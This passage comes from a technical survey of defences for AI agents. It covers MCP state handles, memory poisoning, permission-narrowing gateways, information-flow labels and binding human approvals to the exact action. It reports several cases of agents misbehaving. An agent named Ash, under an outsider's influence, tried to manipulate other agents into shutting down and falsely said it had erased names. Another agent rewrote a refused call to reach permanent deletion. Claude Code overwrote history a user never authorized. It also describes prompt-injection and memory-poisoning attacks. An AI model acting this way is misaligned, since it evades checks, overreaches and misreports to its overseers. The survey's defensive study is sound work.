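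The change was made mainly because sessions were unreliable. Alexander (2026) points out in the original proposal, *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, that the specification never defined when a session began or ended. ChatGPT opened a new one for each tool call, while most desktop applications kept one open until the application closed, and almost none could resume an old one. A sub-agent might share its parent's session or get its own. A developer who stored a shopping cart in the session couldn't predict whether it would vanish after one call or be shared by every conversation in the window.

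Servers that need to keep information between requests now create a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. For a shopping task, the server creates a cart and returns its handle, which the model must include in each later request. Several sub-agents can then fill the same cart while each uses its own browser, which a single session could not support.

Handles are much more exposed than session IDs were, because they appear in chat logs and sub-agents' prompts, and users may copy them into messages. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore forbid servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication. They recommend storing each item under both the handle and the user's ID, and taking the ID from the verified token so that the caller can't choose it. A server without logins has no identity to check, so its handles are bearer credentials.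 Alexander advises making such handles long, random and short-lived.

These are the right rules, but the protocol can't enforce them. MCP treats a handle as an ordinary string, as Alexander acknowledges, so each server's developer has to write the check. One update to the Python kit added its missing comparison, but no shared update can fix the same mistake in a server whose developer forgot to compare a cart's owner with the caller.

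Few servers will need to change much. Alexander had a language model classify 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, and 90% of them never referred to a session ID. Only 2.5% stored application data by session, and 0.5% tied login information to a session.

In the new design, handles are part of the transcript, so they return when a user reopens a chat, even on another device. If the server checks them properly, the conversation regains the cart but not its earlier access rights, because the server relies on the credentials sent with the new request. The same check prevents a colleague who receives the transcript from using the handle to open the cart. If compaction has removed the handle from the context, the model can no longer refer to the cart, although the cart still exists.

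MCP's authorization rules are meant to keep credentials from crossing between services. A server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it, and an application must not use credentials from one authorization server with another. The list of tools may differ between users, but a server can no longer vary it by connection or change it as a side effect of an earlier call.

A malicious application can also exploit consent that a user gave to a legitimate one. Some MCP servers act as a go-between for an outside service and present all their client applications to it under a single identity. The outside service may store the user's consent and skip the question when a different application requests access. The *Security Best Practices* classify this as a confused deputy problem, like that of Tymshare's compiler. They require the go-between to record which applications each user has approved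 and to check that record before forwarding a request.

### Memory as a path between sessions

By default, OpenClaw starts a new session at four every morning, which clears the conversation but not the agent's memory. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could edit their long-term memory file, their daily logs and the instruction files that the harness inserted into every turn. Before compaction, the harness prompted the agent to save anything important. The agent could therefore copy a sentence from a hostile email into permanent storage, when compaction might otherwise have discarded it.

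The danger is greatest when the later session has more authority than the earlier one. Suppose an agent that can only read mail saves a note, based on a stranger's message, that the finance team has approved all data exports. The next day, the same agent runs with access to the customer database and reads the note. The stranger's message is no longer in the context, and the claim appears among the agent's own records. The agent may also be running unattended, because OpenClaw can wake an agent every half hour to look for work.

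*CoSec* (2026), a benchmark for the security of agents that work in communities, includes seven ways to poison an agent's memory. One stores a false claim that someone has approved future disclosures, and another adds a made-up exception to a current rule. A third reuses a real approval that no longer applies, which can easily happen without an attacker. For example, an agent may accurately remember that a manager let it send a report to a client in March and treat that as permission to send April's.

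One case in *Agents of Chaos* shows that an outsider's influence over an agent can last. A researcher who wasn't the owner of the agent Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit the document and later added a list of banned members and "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways. When the researcher reminded Ash to consult the constitution, it tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server when asked to enforce the bans, and it shared the link with other agents unprompted.

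Deleting a memory can also fail. Another researcher demanded that Ash erase the names of people it had written about in public. Ash removed them from its files and said the record was gone, but the names were still in the current session's context, and a different researcher soon caught it contradicting itself. An operator who wants an agent to forget something has to clear it from both the agent's files and the session's context.

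### Limiting what memory carries over

Giving each user a separate memory store, keyed to a verified identity, prevents one person's notes from reaching another person's session. It doesn't help when hostile text arrives in the user's own mail, because the agent then saves the text in that user's store. It also makes an agent less useful to a team that wants it to remember shared decisions.

Another approach is to record where each piece of text came from. OpenClaw adopted this approach after a flaw in how its sessions exchanged messages. When an agent in one session sent a message to another, the receiving session stored it as though its own user had typed it. Anyone who could influence the first agent could therefore give the second session instructions that appeared to carry its user's authority. OpenClaw now labels each message as coming from an outside user, another session or the system.

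The code that builds memory from past conversations uses the label to skip messages from other sessions, regardless of how the model interprets them. The harness also adds a short note before such messages when it assembles the context, but this is a much weaker protection because it only informs the model, which may still obey them. Suwansathit and colleagues write that outsiders can't forge the label because the code accepts only the three permitted values. This check rejects invalid labels, but a valid label can still be false, depending on who was able to set it.

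Labels can also get lost. If the agent summarizes a stranger's email and saves the summary, the harness may record the agent as the author. To avoid this, the harness could label each note with the lowest trust level of anything in the context when the agent wrote it. But after a day of reading mail, nearly every note would have the same low-trust label.

Restricting who may write to memory would stop some attacks, but not the constitution attack, because Ash itself saved the link and the harmful changes came later, in a document outside the memory store. Saving a fixed copy of the document instead of the link would have kept out the later edits. Approvals are better kept outside the agent's memory, in a record that the agent can't change and that the tool checks before acting. A note in memory saying that someone approved an export would then have no effect on the export tool.

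Since none of these measures identifies every hostile note, it is safest to treat restored memory as no more trustworthy than a web page. The harness can start a resumed session with the same restricted permissions it would apply after the agent read a stranger's email, withholding the tools that send data out or change access rights. This would inconvenience ordinary users, because their agent would begin most days unable to do part of its job until a person or an automated rule marked its memories as safe.

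## Shrinking permissions as a session reads private or untrusted data

Suppose an agent can read a company's confidential contracts to answer questions about them, and can email outsiders to arrange deliveries with suppliers. Together, these permissions let it email a contract to a stranger. A gateway that checks each call separately would approve the read and then the email, because neither call breaks a rule.

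*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), which covers agents that query databases, reports that existing controls check one tool call at a time and never add up what a session has disclosed. To close this gap, the software around the agent has to record what the session has done and use that history to limit what the session may do next.

### Forbidding combinations of actions

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a system called the Agentic Principal Chain (APC). When a session begins, trusted software outside the model creates and signs a record. The record lists the resources, action types and classes of data the agent may use, the user's declared task, several budgets (such as a limit on irreversible actions) and the combinations of actions the operator forbids. The signature exposes any change to the record. If the agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's record can't be more permissive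 than the agent's own.

A gateway checks each tool call against this record and against a history of the action types the session has already used. The gateway keeps the history itself, so the agent can't erase entries. Muruaga calls the check against this history "composition closure".

The operator can forbid a pair of action types or a longer sequence. A pair rule stops both types from occurring in the same session, in whichever order, so an agent that has emailed a supplier can't open a confidential file later in that session. A sequence rule applies only when the actions occur in the stated order, even if other calls come between them.

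One of Muruaga's tests shows why pairs aren't enough. Suppose the operator forbids the pair "read" and "send externally", and also the sequence "read, write, send internally". Hostile text then persuades the agent to move confidential material in three calls:

| Call | Action type | Earlier actions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a confidential file | Read | None | Allow |
| Copy part of it into a new document | Write | Read | Allow, since no rule forbids this pair |
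| Send the new document to an internal address | Send internally | Read, write | Refuse, since this completes the forbidden sequence |

If the second call had been an email to an outsider, the pair rule would have stopped it. The three-call version contains no forbidden pair, because people routinely read a file and send it to a colleague. But an assistant that reads a report, writes a summary and sends it to a colleague makes the same three types of call. APC lifts a pair rule when the user's declared task explicitly authorizes both actions, but it makes no such exception for sequences.

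Muruaga proves that no series of permitted calls can produce a forbidden outcome if every such outcome requires some pair of actions and the list of forbidden pairs includes at least one required pair for each outcome. Whichever action in a listed pair comes second, the first is already in the history, so the gateway refuses the second. The gateway has to check calls one at a time, because two parallel calls could otherwise both pass before either entered the history. Of these conditions, a complete list is the difficult one to meet.

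### What the list misses

Muruaga evaluated APC on 3,154 cases. In 609 of them, a live agent made one legitimate tool call, and the test software then added the attacker's call as though the model had requested it, so the model's resistance to injection did not affect the results. These 609 cases came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and workplace-chat tasks.

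| Attack | Success without APC | Success with APC |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% in every domain |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Composition closure was the main protection in the first row. The improvements in the other two rows came from a separate check that compares each call with the user's declared task, so they are not evidence for forbidding combinations.

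Eighteen of the 609 attacks succeeded. Twelve created a calendar event and two changed a scheduled payment, and in all fourteen cases the user's own task involved the same type of action. The other four deleted a file, because the list of forbidden pairs didn't include reading and deleting in the same session. Adding that pair would stop those attacks, but it would also stop an agent from reading old files to decide which to delete.

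Muruaga offers a coverage score to help operators find such omissions. It is the share of identified forbidden outcomes that the rules address, so it can't reveal an outcome that nobody listed. The rules for AgentDojo's office tasks scored 100%, yet all four file deletions happened there.

The full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data in InjecAgent, another benchmark. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded.

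The labels for action types can also be wrong. On Agent Security Bench, APC blocked all 200 disruptive attacks but let through 60 of 200 stealthy ones. The test's classifier had labelled two kinds of data-export tool as "write". An existing pair rule would have blocked them if they had been labelled correctly.

Some harms need only one call. Of InjecAgent's 510 attacks that cause harm directly, 60.4% got past APC because the call was within the agent's permissions. A single call can also combine two actions that are forbidden together. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one call. APC gives each tool exactly one action type, so it wouldn't count that call as a forbidden combination, and the operator would have to restrict the tool separately. *APPA* instead has each tool declare what it will read, and checks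 the email as though the agent had already read the ledger.

The zero in the first row shows that the gateway enforces a good list, but it is weaker evidence that operators will write one. Muruaga configured the action types and rules separately for each benchmark domain, whose attacks are public, and also designed the tests in which an attacker knows the system. Software that is proven correct still needs correct configuration. *Agenra* (2026) presents a policy checker whose core functions have formal proofs, but the application must still describe each tool's effects and classify each source correctly.

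APC also prevented some legitimate work. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when APC refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. Without approvals, completion fell most for banking tasks, from 68.8% to 50.0%. With approvals, completion of travel tasks did not fall. The checks took less than a quarter of a millisecond in 99% of cases on an idle laptop.

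### Withholding data until the permissions have changed

APC intervenes only when the agent attempts the second half of a forbidden pair. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, removes permissions before the agent receives the sensitive data. The mechanism is called the Trust Ratchet because permissions can only shrink during a task. The operator decides in advance which events trigger it, which permissions each event removes and which components must enforce the change.

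1. The agent requests protected data. The harness fetches the data but keeps it out of the model's context.
2. A shared store records the new, narrower permissions. It accepts one update at a time so that parallel calls can't overwrite each other's changes.
3. Every enforcement point switches to the new permissions and discards decisions it made under the old ones. The harness cancels or finishes work already in progress, and the network controls close or recheck open connections.
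4. Each enforcement point confirms the change. The harness releases the data to the model only after the last confirmation. If one is missing or late, the data stays withheld.

The wait matters because an agent can run several calls at once and keep connections open. If the model received the data before the network controls applied the reduced permissions, the agent could send the data out under the old ones.

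Silverlock applies the same principle to responses that arrive in pieces. If the harness can't tell whether a response is sensitive until it has seen the content, it has to collect the whole response first.

Silverlock's example is an agent that reconciles a company's accounts every night. It collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. The task starts with ten minutes of access to the report, the ledgers, the finance channel and a vendor-support tool for certain exceptions. A separate service issues a credential that covers only this task.

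The processor's report counts as protected, so the harness holds it back until the ratchet has removed access to the processor and to vendor support. The agent then receives the report and reads the ledgers. One ledger entry contains a hostile instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The support tool was available when the task began, but the harness now refuses the call. If the agent tries to connect directly to the same destination, the network controls block the connection.

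The agent can still post its summary, so the design limits what a summary may contain. Trusted software stores the result in a fixed format with a status and numerical totals but no free text. The agent can ask the harness to post that stored result to the finance channel, but it can't write its own message there.

The example also shows a drawback that Silverlock doesn't discuss. The vendor-support tool exists to handle exceptions, but the agent can find a discrepancy only by comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then it has lost the tool. A person can't restore the tool within the same task. Someone would have to authorize a new task, which would also start with restricted permissions if it received the protected figures, unless an authorized process had first cleared them for release.

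Silverlock presents a reference architecture and reports no measurements. Nobody has published figures for how many attacks the Trust Ratchet stops, how long the confirmations take or how much useful work it blocks. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad policy will also refuse harmless actions, and that data can still leak through a permitted destination that has been compromised.

### Following the data

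APC and the Trust Ratchet can block an email to a supplier even if it contains nothing from the confidential file. A system could instead check whether the outgoing message contains protected data.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses text matching to restrict where an agent can send data it has read. It registers the files, web pages and tool results that the agent reads and stores fingerprints of short stretches of their content. When a later call would send something across a protected boundary, AGATE compares the outgoing text with the fingerprints and applies the operator's rule for that source and destination. It separately checks that the operator or a real approval has authorized the action, because permission to read a value doesn't include permission to send it.

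In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a value from a local file into a DNS record, part of the internet's public address system. The value is secret, but its name doesn't suggest that. In tests without AGATE, agents on both platforms made the request. The researchers explain how AGATE could match the value to the file, but they didn't run the scenario with AGATE blocking the request.

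The evaluation leaves AGATE's overall protection unclear. Its 153 recorded attack sequences are a collection for study, not a count of attacks that AGATE stopped. Zhang and colleagues also ran 12 business scenarios, in which AGATE's authorization check refused 5 calls when the operator had permitted 22 tools, 5 when each scenario had a minimal list of permitted tools, and 11 when the list was empty. One attack can cause several of these refusals.

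An agent also bypassed AGATE in a simulated mailbox-cleaning task. AGATE refused a call because its content matched a registered source. The agent then changed the call's parameters, and a later call reached the simulated tool for permanent deletion.

Matching text also blocks some harmless calls. AGATE refused at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five of the eight refusals involved legitimate reuse of a file's content, which is hard to avoid when the task is to edit or convert that file. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how many of these tasks failed as a result. They removed four other false refusals by no longer scanning command descriptions, which don't send data anywhere.

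Information-flow control avoids the rewriting problem by checking labels attached to data instead of comparing wording. Each label records who may read the data and whether its source is trusted, and everything derived from the data inherits the restrictions. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced a version of this for Agent Framework, the company's kit for building agents.

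*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to shell commands, which are difficult because a short command can read many files and contact many servers. The system tracks which files and servers a command uses while it runs and combines their labels. In the tests, a command could send data if everything the session had read was trusted, or if the recipient was entitled to read all of it. Otherwise, FLOWSH blocked the request or referred it to a person.

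This policy is more permissive than the Trust Ratchet. An agent that has read a confidential file keeps network access unless it has also read something untrusted. This protects against injection while allowing more work, but an agent that has read only trusted files could still send them to the wrong person by mistake. Operators can remove this exception, but more tasks will then be blocked or need approval.

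Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH on the assumption that an attacker fully controls the model's output from the moment hostile text enters its input. With no approvals available, FLOWSH blocked all 40 attacks, while all 51 succeeded in a sandbox that allowed everything. They then compared the two systems with a person available to approve any action that the system couldn't guarantee was safe:

| Tasks | System | Completed | Approval requests per completed task |
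|---|---|---|---|
| Office-style work | Permissive sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 |
| Office-style work | FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks | Permissive sandbox | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | FLOWSH | 67.8% | 0.4 |

The simulated approver never made a mistake, so the test can't show whether real people decide better when they see fewer requests. Without an approver, FLOWSH completed only 58.8% of the office-style runs. It finished all 18 that used only trusted data, but 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted and confidential data. Most of the work of an agent that answers outside mail using company records would combine both.

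### Getting work done after a restriction

Labels that only become stricter eventually leave an agent unable to do much, a problem researchers call label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how label creep spreads through teams of agents. They measured the share of tool calls involving a sensitive label as a proxy for work that a strict policy might block.

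Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents lowered that share, because the other agents stayed clean for longer. Using more agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of their number. Even the best layout, in which agents communicated only where the task required it, left many calls with sensitive labels. The simulation used no language models, so it shows how labels spread but not how many real tasks would fail.

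Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a label has blocked a call, reading more data can never unblock it. Their system, APPA, therefore suggests permitted ways forward when it refuses a call. An authorized person or rule can approve that one call as an exception without relaxing the session's other restrictions. The agent can also avoid the block by reading untrusted material in a temporary copy of its context, called a branch.

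Suppose a support agent needs to read a public bug report before it updates an internal database. Reading the report directly would make its session untrusted and block the update. Instead, a branch reads the report and returns only a ticket number, a severity level and the affected component's name, each in a predefined format. The harness then discards the branch's context. Hostile text in the report can't reach the main session as an instruction, but it can make the branch return the wrong severity. The operator has to decide whether to trust the returned values, since the format check doesn't verify that they are true.

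In 1,320 test runs with APPA's protections on, Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks. Task completion ranged from 64.2 to 91%, depending on the model and the benchmark. On simulated corporate work, one model completed 88% of its runs. Its completion rate fell to 56.5% without branches and to 35% without the suggested ways forward, and no attacks succeeded in either case. The exceptions therefore helped the model complete many more runs without weakening security in these tests. However, the runs repeated only 44 task designs, and the result depends on accurate descriptions of the tools and exceptions.

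### Splitting a task across sessions

A history that covers only one session is lost when the next one starts. Muruaga tested this by having an agent read confidential data in one session and send it in another. APC allowed it because neither session contained both actions. Muruaga lists this as a known limitation. An attacker could exploit it by planting a delayed instruction, and a user could cause it unintentionally by closing a chat and continuing the next day.

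The Trust Ratchet partly addresses this by having the operator's policy classify a task's inputs, including any restored memory, before the task begins. If any input is unknown, the task starts restricted or does not start. This works only if the label from the earlier session survived or the harness treats unlabelled material as sensitive.

FLOWSH stores its labels with the files. If an agent copies part of a confidential contract into a new file, that file remains confidential when a later session opens it. Commands inside the sandbox can't change the label. The protection is weaker for data that leaves the computer and comes back, because FLOWSH gives everything from a given server the same label. A confidential file stored on a permitted outside service could return with a public label unless the operator had set a stricter one for that service.

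*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies labels to results that an agent saves between requests. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, which contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The model writes a complete plan before any tool runs and receives only a description of the saved invoice. The account number keeps its untrusted label, so a payment tool that requires trusted input rejects it.

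That stops the theft, but it would also stop the payment of a genuine invoice from an outside supplier. Enabling these label checks cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% for single requests and from 62.5% to 35.3% for tasks spread over several requests. The attack success rate fell to 0% and 0.2% respectively, but it was only 0.4% and 0.3% without the labels, because planning in advance had already stopped nearly all attacks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attacks they used hardly tested delayed poisoning. Their results therefore measure the loss in task completion from carrying labels between requests much better than they measure the security benefit.

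*Ghost in the Agent* (Wen, 2026) reconstructs how untrusted data influenced an agent, including through memory that persisted between sessions. The method looks for changes in meaning and effects on decisions as well as copied text, so it can follow data that an agent has paraphrased. Because it analyzes records after the agent has run, it can help an operator find out how a contract leaked but can't stop the email that leaked it.

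## Tying an approval to the exact action that runs

Systems such as FLOWSH and APPA ask a person when their rules can't determine whether an action is safe. The person's answer helps only if the harness applies it to the action the person had in mind. If the harness records only part of what the person agreed to, a genuine approval can let a different action run.

### What an approval has to name

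Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder called "old", and the user approves. The user knows that the agent is working in a project folder on a test machine, but the command may not mention either. In another folder, the same command would delete a different "old", and on another machine it might delete a colleague's files. Many programs read settings from their environment, such as which database to use, so the same command can delete test data or production data depending on those settings. If the approval has no limit on uses, the agent could also run the command again next week, when the folder holds something new.

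The approval therefore has to specify the operation, its target and full arguments, the machine, the working directory, the environment and the number of permitted uses. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested three small services whose approvals carried only a version number, and the services accepted approvals issued for other actions. After a 30-line change put the whole action into each approval, the services refused all six mismatched approvals. Four of the six had the right operation and target, so checking only those two details would have let them through.

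### Comparing fingerprints

A harness can tie an approval to one request with a digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. Changing a single character produces a different digest, and with a modern method nobody can feasibly construct a second text that has the same one. AGATE, which also matches outgoing text against the sources an agent has read, uses digests for approvals. Zhang and colleagues describe the procedure:

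1. AGATE writes out the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format, so that the same request always gives the same digest.
2. When the user approves, AGATE stores the digest with the session, an expiry time and a number of uses.
3. Before a call runs, AGATE computes its digest and looks for a matching approval that is still valid.
4. If the call also passes the other checks, AGATE deducts one use and lets it run.

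If the agent changes an email's recipient after approval, the digest no longer matches and the agent has to ask again. AGATE accepts approvals only from the harness, so a manager's supposed approval in a document has no effect.

A digest protects only the details that go into it. AGATE's digest covers the tool and its arguments, so a command run in two different folders has the same digest unless the folder is one of the arguments. A digest also can't show that two slightly different requests do much the same thing, so AGATE keeps a separate record of targets. If an agent tries to send data to the same target twice, AGATE asks for another approval even if the content has changed.

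The approver also has to see the request that will run. Silverlock recommends building the complete request, freezing it, authorizing it and then executing that same request. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for evaluating models, works similarly. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, Inspect fills in default values and converts the arguments to the types the tool expects before the approver sees them. The tool then runs a request that Inspect rebuilds from the approved version. If the two don't match, for example because the display masked a secret value, the call fails. Inspect also rejects the call if the code that displays it crashes.

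An approval tied to the exact call may not cover everything the resulting program does. In one mode of Codex, the model proposes a single call that runs a script. Inspect's approval rules cover that call but not the calls the script makes to tools on the host machine. Inspect blocks those calls unless the developer has switched off the rule that every call must match one the model proposed.

### Approvals that didn't cover what ran

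Santos-Grueiro looked for failures of this kind in security advisories for OpenClaw, for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. To qualify, an advisory or its public vulnerability record had to name a fixed version, an approval or similar permission, and a lasting effect outside that permission. These rules, which Santos-Grueiro set before reading the advisories, excluded errors in parsing commands, forged approvals, and actions that ran without approval.

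Seventeen advisories qualified. Santos-Grueiro left out four more because their interpretation was open to dispute. In five of the seventeen, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script. In the other twelve, nothing changed, but the approval did not cover what ran.

One of the twelve concerns how OpenClaw can control several machines through one gateway. According to OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026), an approval request did not have to identify the machine, so OpenClaw could accept an approval meant for one machine when running the command on another. The fixed version stores the machine's identity with the approval and refuses to run the command on any other machine.

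OpenClaw's approval prompt left out some of a command's arguments, so the user approved a shorter command than the one that ran. Cursor had a similar flaw in an installation dialog. Claude Code did not check that a plugin's code was the exact version the user had approved, so different code under the same name could take its place.

| Detail that the approval or the check left out | Cases | What the fixes do |
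|---|---|---|
| Program or arguments | 4 | Store the approved program and arguments, or compare them with what runs |
| Arguments on the approver's screen | 2 | Show all of them |
| Machine | 2 | Refuse if the machine differs |
| Working directory | 1 | Tie the approval to the directory |
| Environment | 1 | Tie the approval to the environment, as well as the command and directory |
| Plugin version | 1 | Compare the downloaded code with the approved version |
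| Trusted folder | 1 | Check that a linked folder really belongs to the trusted one |

All of these details belong to the request itself or to the scope of the approval, so a harness could have caught the mismatches without predicting what might change later. The vendors classified four of the five cases that involved a change as timing flaws, but none of the twelve. A team that searched only for timing flaws would miss those twelve.

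OpenClaw also fixed one kind of approval at a time. Version 2026.2.23 tied command approvals to a machine, but standing approvals for file transfers could still apply to the wrong machine until version 2026.8.1, about five months later going by the version numbers. Similarly, OpenClaw added the working directory to single approvals in February and to reusable ones in August.

Nine of the twelve cases concern OpenClaw, so they can't show how common the problem is in other agents. Selecting the cases also took judgment, and an AI agent that applied the same rules to all 21 candidates agreed with Santos-Grueiro on 18. Another reader might count a few more or fewer cases, but the fixes are public, and each adds a check that the product lacked.

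### Matching an answer to a call

A model can request several tool calls at once, so the harness also has to match each of the reviewer's answers to the right call. The approval component of LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, normally pauses once, lists every call that needs review and expects the answers in the same order. If a developer's approval screen sorted the calls by risk and returned the answers in that order, LangChain could apply an approval to the wrong call.

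Since version 1.4.6, LangChain can instead pause separately for each call and match each answer to its call by ID. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release.

An ID does not limit how often a call runs. If a developer sends several answers together and one is invalid, the other calls may run while LangChain still lists them as pending. Answering them again runs them a second time. Developers can also supply a rule that selects which calls need review, and LangChain applies it again after the person has answered. If the rule no longer selects a call, the tool runs even if the person rejected it.

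OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, also comes as a kit for developers. Santos-Grueiro found that in version 1.47.0, one confirmation executes every pending action. The sample code in OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* shows a single yes-or-no prompt for the whole list, so a person who objects to one of five actions must reject all five. The person's software can send the agent a reason for the rejection, and the agent can then propose something else.

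OpenAI's Python kit for building agents ties an ordinary approval to the ID of one call, according to its *Human-in-the-loop* guide. Santos-Grueiro found that version 0.23.1 of the kit also checks a fingerprint of the arguments, so an approval no longer applies if the arguments change while the ID stays the same. This check is the closest that any of these kits comes to AGATE's digest. OpenAI doesn't document what a one-time approval covers in Codex.

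### When "always allow" is safe

Approving every call individually is tiring, so many products let the user approve future calls in advance. In the JavaScript version of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, such an approval covers the same tool for the rest of the run, even after someone saves and resumes it. For example, one of the guide's tools cancels an order. A user who chose "always" when asked about one order would also approve cancelling any other order the agent selected during that run.

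In four of the twelve advisories, the product recorded a reusable approval too broadly. For example, if a user chose "Allow Always" for one exact command in OpenClaw, OpenClaw would then let the same program run with other arguments.

Santos-Grueiro accepts a standing approval only if its recorded scope covers the operation's full input and the system derives a separate authorization from that scope for each call. Whoever writes the approval rule must therefore decide which values to allow for each argument, even if the decision is to allow any value. A rule can easily allow more than intended. In Inspect, a rule for automatic approval can specify some arguments and leave the rest open, and a rule for a tool called "bash" also covers one called "bash_session".

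AGATE lets an operator limit a standing approval by target, expiry date, number of uses, amount per call and total amount. For example, an accounts team could allow payments to one supplier until the end of the month, up to a fixed total. If AGATE can't determine how much a request would spend, the approval doesn't cover it.

Silverlock proposes defining a template once for each kind of task, specifying, for example, which ledgers a reconciliation may read and where it may post the result. Each run then gets only the permissions that the template, the person who started the run and the agent's own service all allow. The operator can later remove permissions that many successful runs never used, or add one whose absence keeps causing legitimate work to fail. Silverlock warns against adding permissions because of repeated refusals alone, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until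 it looks routine.

A precise record of an approval doesn't help if the approval is too broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

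Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a classifier that reviews actions before they run. It suspends the broadest standing approval rules, which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that its list of overly broad rules will always be incomplete. Developers using Anthropic's kit can also mark a custom tool so that no standing rule approves it, although Anthropic notes that in some modes Claude Code can itself still approve the call.

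### What people see and what they catch

In two of the twelve advisories, the approval prompt hid arguments, and developers can easily recreate the problem. OpenHands' sample code shows the model's own summary, then the first 100 characters of the action. A harmful argument could come after the cutoff, and the summary may also be misleading if hostile text has redirected the model. The sample is only a starting point, but some developers will probably copy it.

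Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A human approver may need some explanation to understand a command, but should see the complete action first.

A complete display still doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most of the commands were presumably harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that people were careless. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign of closer scrutiny, but people may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, such as disliking the approach.

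Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured, and approving the command did no harm. They caught the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

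Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers stopped.

The testers worked in an artificial environment, and people might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. But the catch rate was only 17% among people who had seen few prompts, so even with a large improvement, people would still approve many dangerous commands.

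Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

### Asking less often

AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that reviewers who have to check every action end up approving by reflex. It advises pausing an agent only for high-risk decisions and giving the reviewer enough context to make them. Silverlock likewise reserves approvals for decisions that warrant them. Some systems can already prompt less often without giving up their guarantees, as FLOWSH did in its tests.

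When a system prompts for approval less often, how it chooses which actions need approval matters more. OpenHands can require approval only for actions that an analyzer rates as high-risk, so medium- and low-risk actions run without a prompt. Developers can combine fixed rules with a model's risk ratings, and OpenHands then uses the highest rating. By default, it also requires approval for actions whose risk it can't determine.

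Auto mode asks a person when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This makes prompts rare and gives the person a reason to look closely, but it doesn't stop a dangerous action that the classifier allows.

An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. One user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, did not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct this, but the side effects of every version it tried outweighed the benefit. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

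Checking a digest avoids this mistake because it compares the request with a recorded decision instead of inferring consent from a conversation. Someone must still make that decision first, and people seem to engage more with a plan than with its fiftieth command. But approving a plan doesn't approve every command the agent later uses to carry it out. To count as a standing approval under Santos-Grueiro's conditions, the plan would have to state limits the harness can check, such as which files the agent may change, on which machine and how many times. A person could then make one considered decision, and the harness could check each call against it.

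## Checking authority again when a queued action runs

An approval can describe an action exactly and still be out of date when the action runs. Suppose a manager approves a software release at noon, and the release waits in a queue. At two o'clock the manager reads a bug report and withdraws the approval. When the release reaches the front of the queue at three, its target and arguments still match what the manager approved, so a harness that checks only those will publish it.

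A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw occurs when a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old result. The gap between the check and the action may last a few milliseconds in ordinary software, but it can last hours when an agent is planning or waiting for a person or another machine.

### Five approvals that outlived the facts behind them

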